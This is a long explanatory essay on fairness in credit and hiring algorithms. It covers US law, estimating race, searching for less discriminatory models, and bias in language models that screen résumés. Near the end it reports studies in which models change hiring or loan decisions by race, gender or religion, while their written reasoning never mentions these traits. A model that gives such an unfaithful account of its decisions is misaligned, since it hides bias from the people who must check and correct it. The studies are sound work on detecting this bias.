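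American law bans separate cut-offs in employment tests, and public bodies must also obey the Constitution. Courts almost never accept a rule that sorts people by race, but they are more tolerant of rules that sort by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man complained that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the complaint because considering sex made the predictions more accurate. The ruling does not settle whether the practice is discriminatory, because he had relied on his right to due process, not on equal protection.

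Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that American law leaves more room to use data on race than people assume. A program might use race only to decide which other facts to rely on. For example, if frequent changes of address predict default among White borrowers but not among Black ones, the program could consider them only for White borrowers. Hellman thinks this need not be disparate treatment. A lender that tried it would still be taking a risk, since the program would have to know each applicant's race.

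### Choosing a model with race in view

Suppose an American bank has two models that predict default equally well. Model A approves 62% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, while model B approves 60% and 52%. The bank uses these figures to choose B, then runs it without data on race. B will reject some White applicants whom A would have approved. But it will make the same decision on identical files whatever the applicant's race, whereas separate cut-offs by race could lead the bank to reject a White applicant and approve a Black applicant with the same file.

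The main legal worry is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which New Haven lost because it had discarded a promotion exam. But the judgment allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) therefore suggested that designers should build fairness in from the start, because changing a model after seeing its results might be unlawful.

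Pauline Kim disagreed in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). In *Ricci*, New Haven's firefighters had studied for an exam and passed it before the city discarded the results. A firm that changes its model for future applicants doesn't deprive anyone of a result they have already earned. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim adds that many different models could do the same job, so nobody is entitled to the one that happens to favour them. This is the more convincing reading of *Ricci*. It also suggests that firms should compare models before launch and never re-rank people who already have their results.

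Later cases have made the law stricter about how individuals are treated, but they have not settled the choice of model. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of applicants' race in admissions. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) it held that White, male or heterosexual workers need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim, so if a separate cut-off disadvantages them, they can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

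The closest comparison is a selective public school in Virginia whose board wanted a more diverse intake and adopted admissions rules that ignored race. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion, however, condemns even neutral changes made for such a purpose. A bank that chose model B would face less legal risk if it could also show a reason unrelated to race, such as fewer errors on new applicants.

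### Inferring race from names and addresses

American credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, where they have to ask. Regulators and researchers therefore often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

In this formula, *r* is a race, *s* a surname and *g* a neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race *r* who live in that neighbourhood. The denominator adds up the same product for every race *r′*. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

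Half the people with a given surname might be Black and half White, and a neighbourhood might be home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is then (0.5 × 0.0004) / (0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0001), or 80%.

Marc Elliott and colleagues (2009) tested the method on 1,921,133 members of an American health plan. The estimates had an overall correlation of 0.76 with members' self-reported race, where 1 would be perfect. The method did poorly for Native Americans and people of mixed race.

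Even if the probabilities are correct, the estimated gap can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 a 20% chance, and everyone else is White. The table compares a lender that approves 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants with one that ignores race but approves 40% of the first thousand and 60% of the second:

| | True gap | Each person counted by probability | Each person assigned to the likelier race |
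|---|---|---|---|
| Lender goes by race | 20 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| Lender goes by name or neighbourhood | 12 points | 12 points | 20 points |

An auditor who weights people by their probability of belonging to each race will therefore miss most of the gap between races if the lender bases decisions on race itself. Assigning each person to whichever race is more likely can exaggerate the gap, as Jiahao Chen and colleagues found with mortgage data in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019).

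One solution is to report a range. The American tax authority does not record race, so Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated it for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). They used one method that tends to understate a gap and another that tends to overstate it, and found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is a serious disparity. Inferring race can thus reveal a large gap among many thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for deciding a particular person's race and a worse one for changing that person's result.

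### Measuring a gap without holding the data

A *trusted third party* can hold the data instead. The national statistics office compared the Dutch education agency's selections with its own records of migration background and supplied only totals for each group. These showed that the agency had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. This approach relies on recorded facts instead of guesses, but it covers only the categories that the office records, and country of birth is not the same as ethnicity. Totals are also of little use for training a model. Article 4a forbids a private firm to pass special-category data to other parties, so it would be safer for the firm to send its decisions to whoever already lawfully holds the data on ethnicity.

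With *encrypted computation*, a bank can count the Roma applicants it approves without anyone seeing an individual's ethnicity. Each applicant writes 1 if she is Roma and 0 if not, then randomly splits that number into two that add up to it once any thousands are dropped. A Roma applicant might send 412 to the bank and 589 to an equality body, which add up to 1,001 and so count as 1. Either number alone is random, so neither recipient can tell whether she is Roma. The bank and the equality body each add up their numbers for all approved applicants. Adding the two totals and dropping the thousands gives the number of approved Roma applicants, as long as it is below 1,000.

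Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed in *Blind Justice* (2018) that a firm can also train a model to meet a fairness constraint in this way, and that a regulator can check it. The method keeps people's answers private but can't detect false ones. It also doesn't fully protect very small groups. If only one Roma person applied, the total would reveal the bank's decision about her. An auditor can't open individual files to find out why a gap exists. In *Fairness versus Privacy*, the Amsterdam research group UCDS describes such ways of protecting privacy as understudied.

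*Synthetic data* are invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Article 4a requires firms to consider them first, but they often can't replace the real data. To reproduce a link between ethnicity and rejected loans, the program that generates the records must learn it, usually from real files that include ethnicity. Copying those files closely may expose the people in them, while copying them loosely may blur the patterns for small minorities. Invented applicants can't show whom an employer has turned away, but they are more useful for testing how software responds to a change in a file, as with the artificial résumés that Yu and colleagues built from population statistics.

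## Whether less discrimination means less accuracy

A bank that can measure the gap between groups still has to decide how much accuracy it would give up to close it. The earlier example assumed that it would give up none, because the two models predicted default equally well and one approved more Black applicants. This may not always be possible, because a condition such as equal selection rates leaves fewer rules to choose from when a program looks for the most accurate one. The best rule that meets the condition may be as accurate as the best rule overall, but it can't be more accurate.

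The argument is valid for the best possible rule, but firms rarely have that rule and instead use one of many good ones. Many models can be equally accurate at the same task and still decide differently about particular people, which is called *model multiplicity*. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a system has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. Such a model is a *less discriminatory algorithm*, the kind of alternative that can win an American disparate-impact case at the third step. They conclude that a firm defending its model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for an alternative before using the model.

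### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer, and 50 in each group are qualified:

| | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 30, of whom 25 are qualified | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Model 2 | 45, of whom 35 are qualified | 45, of whom 35 are qualified | 25 + 25 = 50 |

In group 1, for example, model 1 wrongly selects 10 people and misses 10 qualified ones. Both models are right in 150 of 200 cases, but the groups' selection rates differ by 20 percentage points under model 1 and are equal under model 2.

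The employer may still prefer model 1, because model 2 selects 20 unqualified people instead of 15, and hiring an unqualified person may do more harm than missing a qualified one. The employer therefore has to say which errors matter, and how much, before comparing models. Switching to model 2 would also hurt some qualified people in group 1, since it selects five fewer of them.

Equally accurate models can disagree because many people are close to the cut-off. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying a loan, approving her is right 52% of the time and rejecting her 48% of the time. Rejecting her instead of approving her adds 0.04 errors on average, so a lender could reverse 25 such decisions and expect one extra mistake. In general, the average increase is |2*p* − 1| errors per reversal, where *p* is the person's chance of repaying.

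Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, used this formula to calculate how little accuracy could be lost in closing a gap in selection rates. In the 1,000-person German Credit dataset, removing the gap between men and women lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same was true of the gap between older and younger people in a much larger health dataset. In the American census data on income, the loss was slightly more than two points.

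These figures are for what is possible in principle, because Dai and colleagues count any assignment of decisions to people as a model, even if no ordinary training method would produce it. Their method also uses each person's sex or age to pick the decisions to reverse, which raises the same legal problem as separate cut-offs.

Multiplicity also makes individual results look arbitrary. In the German Credit dataset, a model chosen at random from those within two points of the best reverses 12% of the best model's decisions. Removing the gap between women and men meant reversing the decisions on 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, which Dai and colleagues count as a further inequality. But their method makes only reversals that narrow the gap, so these women went from rejection to approval.

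### Where accuracy and equal selection must conflict

Reducing discrimination does conflict with accuracy when base rates differ, as they did at the tax office. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group 1 are qualified and 40 of 100 in group 2, so a flawless model selects 60 and 40. To select both groups at the same rate, an employer has to turn away 20 qualified people from group 1, select 20 unqualified people from group 2, or make a mix of these mistakes that adds up to 20. That is 20 mistakes in 200 cases, so a model with equal selection rates can be at most 90% accurate.

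Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove the general rule. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ expresses how bad it is to select an unqualified person. The highest utility that a model without a gap can reach is:

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' base rates, where BR₁ is higher than BR₂. In the example, with λ = 1, U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

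Any model with a utility of U* or less has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. An employer whose model is right in 75% of these cases therefore can't claim that the gap is necessary for that accuracy. In the datasets that Laufer and colleagues examined, the limit applied only at accuracy levels that real models are unlikely to reach.

However, the theorem allows the alternative to use the true outcomes, which nobody knows when making the decision. It shows that an alternative can exist, but it doesn't provide one that a firm could train.

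### Searching for a better model

Laufer and colleagues also prove that determining whether a better alternative exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a long list to reach an exact total, where getting close is much easier. Similarly, a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one. A law that required the smallest possible gap might therefore be impractical, but this difficulty doesn't apply to a legal test of whether a *significantly* smaller gap was available.

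Real firms have only samples of data, so the team also tried a search that any firm could run. It retrained the same kind of model on random resamples of the data, or with a different random starting point, without using the protected trait in training. It then kept the model with the smallest gap out of 100 and measured that model on fresh data. The table gives the results for the census data, compared with the average of the 100 candidates:

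| Kind of model | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, new starting point | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 |

Every change except the decision tree's loss of utility was statistically significant. For the random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap shrank and utility rose. For logistic regression, a simpler weighted formula, the gap shrank but utility fell. The search had no measurable effect in German Credit, where the sample and the original gap were both small.

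These gains are modest, partly because the search relies on luck. Dai and colleagues found that deliberately searching for the smallest gap always beat random sampling, by a margin that depended on the data. In German Credit, picking the fairest of 40 random models within two points of the best would have cut the gap by 46%. In the health data, randomly sampling from all possible models barely helped, and sampling only simple ones worked better.

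They also found that the number of acceptable models grows very quickly as a firm tolerates more error, which improves its chances of finding a fair one. But in a large dataset, almost all of those models have about as much error as the firm allows. A firm that picks at random among models up to two points less accurate than the best should expect to lose about two points of accuracy.

A firm can also compare different kinds of model, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends as a cheap first step. Some of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil-rights group. The paper reports that a third approach, training a model to bring the groups' predictions closer together, cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

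### When a search has gone far enough

Lenders have objected that a search for less discriminatory models could go on for ever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule for searches that retrain models at random. A firm first decides how large an improvement would justify the cost of training one more model. It stops when it can be confident that the expected improvement is smaller than that.

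The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average amount by which it would do so. After *t* models, the firm can be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than:

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After 100 models, this is 7.4%. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 8 points, so the expected improvement is at most 0.074 × 8, or about 0.6 points. After 1,000 models, it is at most 0.08 points. The firm can show this calculation to a court or its own compliance staff.

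The rule is cautious because it assumes that any better model might have no gap. In tests on American income, employment and mortgage data, after about 60 models the true gain from one more had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. Gaps between groups often varied by about 20 points from model to model, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. But for random forests on the mortgage data, choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points.

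Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but the team used only 3,000 cases at a time. A lender with millions of records would pay more per model and would probably see less variation between models. The certificate also covers only the kind of retraining the firm chose, so a firm that is predicting the wrong thing can satisfy the rule and still miss the most useful change.

### Proving that an alternative exists

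An applicant who sues has to show that a particular alternative would work, and good performance on past data doesn't prove that. Laufer and colleagues demonstrate this with an absurd rule. Suppose a lender's old records show who repaid, while its newer records show whom it approved but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The rule approves only the people who repaid in the old records and every applicant in the newer ones. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and approves every group at the same rate in the newer ones, but no lender could use it.

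A developer would expose such a rule by testing it on cases not used to build it, but in court there may be no such cases left. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the existing one, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. This is easiest to judge when both models are of the same kind. If the claimant offers a huge neural network in place of a simple formula, the network may just have memorised the data.

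New data can also reveal a difference between two models that nobody could have seen before launch. Holding a firm liable for picking the wrong one would be harsh if they looked identical at the time, though the firm should switch once it knows. Laufer and colleagues leave courts to decide how to treat such a firm.

With enough labelled data, a statistical test can help show whether an algorithm could be made fairer without becoming less accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, train an alternative algorithm on one part of the data and check on the rest whether its improvement is larger than chance would explain. They repeat this with different random splits and use the median result, so that an analyst can't report only the luckiest split. Applying the test to the hospital software of 2019, they found that large gains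 in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy.

Claimants rarely have the firm's data or the money to train a large model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to estimate what a large model could achieve by training several small ones. The claimant trains as few as seven small models with different penalties for the gap, then fits a curve showing the lowest prediction error possible at each size of gap. A formula extends the curve to models as large as the firm's. If the firm's model has a much larger gap than the curve predicts for its level of error, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap should exist. The firm would have to disclose only a small sample of its data, the size of its model and the amount of training data.

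This would help applicants such as those suing Workday, but it is not ready for court. Cen and colleagues tested it only on invented data, and several curves fitted the same results, so the firm's expert could choose a different one.

### Gains that vanish on new data

A firm that tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups may have found a fluke, and it could also exploit such flukes on purpose. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) compare this practice to scientists rerunning an analysis until the result looks significant. They trained four kinds of model on mortgage records from Boston, using a method meant to reduce the gap between men and women, and split the data into training and test sets in ten ways. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other kind. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest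 of the four, so a lender that reported only that split could make logistic regression look like the least discriminatory choice.

Even results reported honestly may not hold when the population changes. The same team trained models on one area of Boston and tested them on another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points, while the model's accuracy rose from 82% to 92%. A lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was improving. The gap widened in all eight of the team's comparisons, four with the mortgage records and four with census data on income.

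These results are a serious objection to any claim that rests on a single test, but they don't show that the search is pointless. When Laufer and colleagues measured their gains on fresh data, the gains in the census data remained. The fresh data came from the same population, however, so they are little evidence of how a model would perform in another city.

### Accuracy measured against biased labels

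The argument that a constraint can only reduce accuracy depends on the labels being right. Suppose that both groups again have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, but past managers recorded 20 of the qualified people in group 2 as unqualified. A model that reproduces the records selects 50 people from group 1 and 30 from group 2. It matches all the records but is correct for only 90% of applicants. A model that selects exactly the qualified people selects 50 from each group and is correct for every applicant, but it matches only 90% of the records. Measured against the records, closing the gap between the groups therefore appears to lower accuracy by ten percentage points, although it actually raises accuracy by ten.

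Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that a fairness constraint can correct for this. Under their assumptions, a model trained on badly biased records can be the most accurate model on the true data if it is required to have equal true positive rates across groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models. The guarantee holds only if the most accurate model on the true data is itself fair and the bias stays within certain limits. A firm that has only the biased records can't easily check either condition.

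Wrong labels can also hide a gap in performance between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested programs that outline parts of a photograph, and deliberately corrupted the outlines used as correct answers. As the corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. An engineer who worked to close the measured gap could have made the true one worse. The same problem affects any claim that two models are equally accurate, but not a gap in selection rates, which is calculated without labels.

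### What lenders do, and what an organisation should record

American lenders have looked for less discriminatory models for longer than most firms. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Most of those who described a search said their firm removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few firms build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Business executives decide whether to adopt the fairer model, and many accept almost no loss of performance. One participant said modellers would treat a difference of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy as meaningful.

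Another participant pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates that loss as a model ages can hardly call a smaller loss unacceptable when the benefit is less discrimination.

Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build models, because they fear a disparate-treatment claim. One firm told developers whose model failed the bias test to change it, but did not let them see the results. Another limits how often developers can run an automatic bias check, because 150 attempts might amount to using race indirectly. Such limits reduce the legal risk but make the search for less discriminatory models less effective.

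An organisation that wants to search properly, and to be able to prove it, should:

1. Write down before training what the model is for, which gap it will measure, how much accuracy it would give up and when it will stop searching.
2. Check the labels, and vary the target, the inputs and the kind of model as well as retraining at random.
3. Choose between candidates on one set of data and test the winner on another, using several splits and, if possible, a later year or a different place.
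4. Keep the accuracy and gap of every candidate, including the rejected ones, and the reasons for the final choice.

Firms may worry that the fourth step will give their opponents evidence. In the census experiments with random forests, the model that Laufer and colleagues selected from the 100 had the smallest gap on fresh data only 30% to 37% of the time. A careful firm will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and a court should not treat that alone as a sign of bad faith.

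## Whether a language model can be made to ignore who a person is

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Most employers that use one to read job applications rent it from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They can change the *prompt*, the text they send to the model, but not the model itself. So they usually can't do what a lender can do with a credit model, which is to retrain it hundreds of times and keep the version with the smallest gap between groups.

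Race and gender are also harder to hide from a language model, because a résumé has no column for sex that an engineer could delete. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to make 4,000 versions, each suggesting one of four ethnic groups in Singapore and one of two genders. Language models were good at working out which group each version suggested. The languages listed were enough on their own to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. The models also favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

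A third difference is that one language model serves many tasks. It may screen a nurse's application, estimate an engineer's salary and answer a doctor's question about a pregnant patient. Its developer can't measure selection rates for every use in advance, and a model that never considered a person's sex would give dangerous medical advice. The aim is therefore to make the model ignore who a person is in some decisions but not others.

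### An instruction that worked in simple cases

An early experiment suggested that asking a language model to ignore who a person is might be enough. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant someone a visa or a loan. A "yes" was always good for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

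The model's answer was more likely to be yes for women, non-binary people and people of other races than for a White man of 60, and less likely to be yes for older people. The differences by race and gender were smaller when names signalled these traits than when the question stated them outright.

The team measured each gap as a difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a yes. A gap of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%. In one of the most effective instructions, the team told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. In another, they asked it to decide as if those characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each instruction lowered the average gap to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The model's answers still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so it had not narrowed the gap by giving everyone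 the same answer.

Claude 2.0 is now several generations old, and the questions described each person in a single paragraph. A recruiter would also give the model a full résumé, details of the employer and some guidance on whom to select.

### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Two years later, Karvonen and Marks added those details in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models whether to interview candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race or gender, mostly names. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as in the earlier work. They then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

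When details about Meta were in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to White candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small, which anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some single instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. White and male applicants in the United States could sue over such gaps.

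The gaps were also hard to predict. The gap in the Meta test vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias and then introduce it by adding one sentence. The researchers also deleted all phrases from Meta's description of its culture that might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, such as its mention of people from all backgrounds, but the gaps remained about as large.

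The scenarios mostly lacked a detailed job description, which a real recruiter would normally include. This may matter because *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit using 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description to match candidates against. That result is reassuring, but an average near zero could hide gaps that run in opposite directions for different jobs.

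### Written reasoning does not reveal the bias

An employer may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading the reasons it writes down. Karvonen and Marks searched these explanations for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with the help of GPT-4o, and found none, even where the gaps between groups were significant. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either trait.

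Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unspoken biases. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might influence a decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the feature and one that plays it down or removes it. The team counted a feature as an unspoken bias if it changed decisions significantly and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

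In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, every unspoken gender bias favoured women, and every unspoken racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. In hiring, the gaps were mostly between 3 and 5 points. In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about religion. It described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as acceptable in the other, and did not cite religion as a reason.

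The method also found biases that an audit of race and sex would miss. Three models approved loans more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2 to 5 points. Two of these models also favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3 to 4 points. Formal writing is a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan, but it often reflects schooling and class. Few discrimination laws would cover an applicant who was denied a loan for this reason.

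Some models mention what influences their decisions more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one feature related to race in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. A bias is easier to find when the model mentions it, but it still affects the decision. Training a model to reason at length did not help much either. On loans, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unspoken biases as a related model without that training.

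### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove race and gender from the model's calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and updates that list in each layer. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, moving the point in one direction can make the model treat the text as more formal or, in another direction, associate it more closely with women.

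To neutralise race, the researchers take four steps in each layer:

1. They run the model on short invented profiles of Black and White people and average the activations for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other. They divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, and then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*, that is associated with race.
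3. They measure how far each group's average lies along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real application, they move every activation along *u* until it reaches *b*.

The last step uses the formula:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the original activation, *v·u* is its position along the direction, and *v′* is the edited activation. Suppose the average for White people is at 3 and the average for Black people is at 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves down by 0.7, and one at 1.2 moves up by 0.8. Both end at 2, so their position along this direction no longer indicates race. The researchers do the same for gender.

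The first attempt set the position to zero, which is a simpler edit, but it damaged some models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers. The midpoint probably works better because it lies within the range the model normally handles.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four models tested, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from short profiles that contained no such clue, so they seem to capture something more general than a list of names.

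The researchers measured the cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Three of the models lost little, but the fourth lost 3.7 points, which is substantial. In settings without bias, the edit changed the models' acceptance rates for candidates by at most 1.8 points.

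This is the best result so far for any correction tested under realistic conditions. However, the method requires access to a model's internal values, so employers who rent a closed model can't use it, though the model's developer could. The tests covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. They did not cover age, disability or class, and it is unclear whether something as varied as class corresponds to a single direction.

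*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing a trait does not guarantee fairness, because the trait can be entangled with information the task needs, and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), researchers removed a gender direction from Qwen models that recommend books and films. Changing the gender in the request then altered the recommendations more than before. Recommending books and films differs from hiring, since people's tastes may be linked to gender in many ways, but the result shows that an employer can't assume an edit will work without testing it.

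### Why the favoured group changes

The experiments so far mostly found a preference for women, but others have found that models favour men. The difference is partly due to the task. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models separately how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay, using the same résumés each time. Overall, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, so an auditor who checked only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favoured women. Yet most of the models offered women less money, though the overall pay gap was less than 3 cents in the dollar.

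A larger experiment on pay also found an advantage for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. The male versions received higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%, so the fairness role did not remove the gap.

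However, the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The candidate might be "decisive" in a male version and "empathetic" in a female one. To separate the two effects, the team swapped names and descriptions on 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Much of the headline result therefore comes from adjectives that the researchers added. The finding still matters because human referees also tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive, so real applications may contain the same difference.

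The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models rate women and men. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. When it used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the averages fell to 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men, and only the women's drop was statistically significant.

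The same study compared job advertisements that promised equal opportunity with ones that asked for "cultural fit" and polish. Under the second kind, the average score of Black candidates fell from 8.45 to 6.25, and that of White candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16. Black candidates' lead therefore shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. The wording removed nearly all of their advantage but did not put them behind, although the study describes the change as a penalty on candidates who are not White. The prompts also stated each candidate's race explicitly, which real applications rarely do.

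The cue that signals a person's group also makes a difference. Developers train models to avoid open prejudice, but this training may not cover less obvious cues. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 rejected the claim that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names when asked who should lead a management workshop. A model can therefore pass a test that asks directly about a stereotype and still act on that stereotype.

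Models can also discriminate by dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Fairness instructions hid this bias without removing it. A model might therefore favour an applicant with a Black-sounding name but mark down an applicant whose cover letter contains African American grammar. An employer could have another program rewrite every letter in standard English, but the rewriting might change what an applicant meant, and it would treat the dialect as a fault.

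Finally, models differ because their developers train them differently. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for Claude 2.0's preferences. The people who rated its answers during training may have had different views from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Neither explanation has strong evidence, because testing them would require retraining large models, which is expensive.

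### Removing the name

An employer that can't edit a model can still edit the text it gives the model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared this approach with giving the model an instruction. They used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and varied only the candidate's first name. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a small difference that could still decide between two otherwise equal candidates.

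Telling the models to completely disregard name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. In the four models that the team could compare with and without names, removing the name eliminated almost all of a 0.14-point gap. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions were identical without the name. The experiment shows that the name caused the gap, but not that redaction would work on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender. The Singapore experiment is better evidence on that question, and the models' preferences there persisted without any names.

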